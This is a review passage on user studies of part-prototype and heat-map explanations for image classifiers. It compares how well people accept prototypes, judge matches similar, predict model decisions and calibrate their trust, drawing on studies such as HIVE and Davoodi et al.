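If part-based explanations match the way people reason about objects, they should help people predict a model's output. Researchers call how well people can do this simulatability. For example, someone who learns that a classifier labelled a bird because of its beak and wings should have a better idea of how it will label the next one.

Many studies measure either which explanation people prefer or whether people can find the same part in a new picture. Both are easier to measure than whether people can predict the model. A person could like a "beak" prototype and recognise it every time without being able to predict the model, because the prototype's score might depend on the background or have little effect on the decision.

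### Acceptable parts, unconvincing matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, measured all three. They trained prototype networks on CUB, photographs of cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals from ImageNet, and recruited paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

To test the prototypes, they showed people two marked patches from different networks and let them choose one, both or neither. Participants had to imagine someone pointing to the patch and saying that the picture shows a bird "because of this part". In the similarity test, people judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new picture showed the same thing. In the prediction test, they worked out the network's answer from its explanation. Five networks went through all three tests:

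| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as reasons, but saw a resemblance in fewer than half of its matches. So someone can accept an explanation that points to a part, yet reject the comparison behind it. Davoodi and colleagues point out that to classify a picture correctly, a network only needs to place it closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes, even if the picture and the prototypes look different to a person. When they gave TesNet a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, it was still about 88% accurate, but its matches looked very dissimilar.

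In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found the same gap when they asked people to rate the similarity of each match. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Davoodi and colleagues criticise such ratings because people interpret the points on a scale differently, but they reached the same conclusion by asking people to make simpler choices.

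Newer part concepts seem easier to recognise. In a study of *DisParQ*, the method that learns part concepts without labels, 120 people rated how consistently each concept captured the same part in pictures of birds, cars and other objects. They then chose which of four regions in a new picture matched the concept, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ's concepts, 60% for those of PIP-Net, another prototype network, and 53% for those of CFM, which finds concepts with the help of a model trained on pictures and text. DisParQ's concepts were also rated significantly more consistent.

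Most people could tell what a DisParQ concept referred to, although they picked the wrong region about three times in ten. But participants did not have to predict a classifier's answer in either task. They could match one wheel to another without knowing whether the wheel made the classifier more likely to choose one model of car over another.

### Reading the answer off the explanation

The high prediction figures for ProtoPNet and TesNet are less impressive than they look. Participants saw the ten prototypes that best matched a picture, in order of strength, each with a relative confidence and its class number. The instructions told them to look at those numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes, including the strongest, belonged to class 17, participants could guess that the network chose class 17 without looking at the bird. This probably explains how people could predict 96% of ProtoPNet's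 decisions even though they found only 40% of its matches similar.

Davoodi and colleagues also included only pictures for which the network would give the same answer using those ten prototypes alone, because otherwise participants would have lacked information that the decision needed. For ProtoPool, only 12% of decisions on CUB met this condition, and people correctly predicted fewer than half of its decisions even in the selected cases. Each of its prototypes can belong to several classes, which makes the vote harder to follow. The experiment shows that people can follow a simple weighted vote when they see the votes, but it does not show that the pictures of parts help them.

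Kim and colleagues removed most of this numerical information. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants had to pick a bird's species from four unnamed candidates, each shown with the network's explanation. When the network's prediction was correct, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, whose heat maps have no named or matched parts.

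The researchers had simplified the explanations from both prototype methods after the full versions overwhelmed people in early trials. They showed ProtoPNet's explanations without scores or weights and had participants follow only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. Davoodi and colleagues object that leaving out the scores hides how the network decides, which is a fair reason not to judge ProtoPNet by the 54.5% figure. But together the two studies suggest that people predict ProtoPNet well from its numbers and only moderately well from its parts.

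Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the network's choice only for Grad-CAM and BagNet. For BagNet, participants had to pick the heat map with the most evidence. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps for the classes it scored highest looked much alike. These maps show exactly the evidence BagNet adds up, so even a completely faithful explanation can be hard to use.

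### A pilot with isolated parts

IsoPartFormer processes each part separately to prevent leakage, so it can help test whether a more faithful part-based explanation is also more useful. Tomczyk and colleagues compared it with two other part-based classifiers and Grad-CAM in a pilot study of 33 people, using a procedure adapted from *HIVE*. Participants tried to pick a bird's true species from four candidates and to predict the model's decision, and they rated their confidence.

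| Method | True species picked | Decision predicted | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |

IsoPartFormer scored highest on both tasks, but the differences are small for a study of this size. All eight percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 99, which suggests three answers per person for each method. If so, people correctly predicted 51 of IsoPartFormer's decisions and 46 of ProtoViT's, and a lead of five answers could easily be due to chance. Tomczyk and colleagues report only one significant difference, between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), and they don't make clear which measure it refers to.

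People did not always predict a model better when its explanations were more faithful. When the researchers removed parts from pictures, PDiscoFormer's explanations predicted the effects better than ProtoViT's, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.11. Yet people predicted ProtoViT's decisions correctly more often. Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Grad-CAM, though they measured how well its heat maps located the object rather than how faithful they were. Their automatic measures had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

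### When the explanation is no longer there

In a stricter test, people study explanations and then predict the model's answers to new pictures shown without explanations. They can't read the answer off an explanation, so they need to have learned something about the model to predict well. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps this way with 1,150 people, who saw pictures with the classifier's labels and heat maps, then predicted its labels for other pictures with the heat maps hidden.

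Some heat maps improved people's predictions when the classifier had learned a misleading cue or relied on details that an untrained person would not know to look for. None of the methods helped in the other scenario, which used ImageNet pictures. A heat map is probably most useful when it draws attention to something surprising. One that highlights a fox's face, where the viewer was already looking, doesn't show what about the face led to the label.

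Part-based explanations might do better because they can give more information about what the classifier detected. *CRAFT* provides some support for this, reporting that its concept-based explanations improved on earlier methods in two of the three scenarios. But CRAFT's concepts need not be parts, and the studies above did not test prototype networks this way, since their participants could see the explanation when they answered.

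Colin and colleagues also found that standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted which heat maps would help people. Faithfulness still matters, because an unfaithful explanation could help people predict a model on familiar pictures, where the feature it cites usually appears with the one the model uses, and then mislead them on unusual ones. For example, if a model told cups from buckets by their backgrounds, a false explanation about handles would work for cups on tables and buckets on grass, but people relying on it would mispredict the model's answer for a bucket on a table.

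### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can also have too many parts to be useful. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels a scene as a bedroom. The explanation is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, beginning with a bed (+4.2) and a coffee table (−1.5) and ending with a flower (−0.1). Most of these concepts are whole objects, but they relate to a bedroom roughly as parts relate to a chair.

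In a study of 125 people, participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the relevant concepts in each picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32, so people will accept longer explanations than they can use well. People who miss about two-fifths of the relevant concepts when adding up their contributions are likely to get the wrong total, unless the missed contributions are small.

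Short explanations did not help much either. With 8 concepts, people correctly predicted the model's output 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the explanation was a set of example pictures. Individual scores varied widely, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred concept-based explanations because these resembled human reasoning, but that preference was evidently not a good guide to how much concepts would help.

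DisParQ uses at most 16 concepts per picture and IsoPartFormer uses at most 21 terms, so both stay within the limit of 32. ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only a small selection of its 2,000 prototypes, so they are readable but may omit prototypes that affected the answer.

### Confidence without accuracy

A familiar explanation could do harm if it made people more confident without making them more accurate. To test for this, Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time, with its explanation, and asked how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often participants believed predictions about birds.

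| Method | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for whatever answer one is given. Participants may have noticed what looked right about a matched wing and overlooked what looked wrong.

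However, the study had no group that saw predictions without explanations. The researchers had hidden the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew, so without an explanation, participants would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that these explanations did not prevent misplaced trust, but not that they caused it, since people with little knowledge of birds might have believed the computer anyway. ProtoPNet's explanations also helped participants somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and helped more than Grad-CAM's did.

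In a small preference study by Wan and colleagues, people chose the explanations from the researchers' system more often when these included verbal labels, even though the labels played no part in the classification. This comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation's form, but the study did not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors. Testing this would require showing different groups the same predictions with a faithful part-based explanation, a plausible but false one, or none, and comparing how often each group accepted the wrong answers.

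People also seem to overestimate their own understanding. In the *HIVE* studies, participants rated their understanding 3.8 on average after the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

Even so, participants highly valued explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as driving. But these explanations were not reliable enough for checking a system's reasons, as a driver might reasonably want to do. When the network had chosen wrongly, people picked the true species from four candidates only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. This test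 did not include the prototype networks.

The IsoPartFormer pilot suggests that overconfidence can be avoided. Its participants were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas with PDiscoFormer they were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Tomczyk and colleagues also report that people picked the true species 57.1% of the time when IsoPartFormer had been right. If IsoPartFormer was right in about half of the trials, as the percentages suggest, people picked the true species in only about 30% of the trials in which it was wrong, not much better than guessing. Their lower confidence may mean they sensed a problem, but the explanation usually didn't lead them to the right species.
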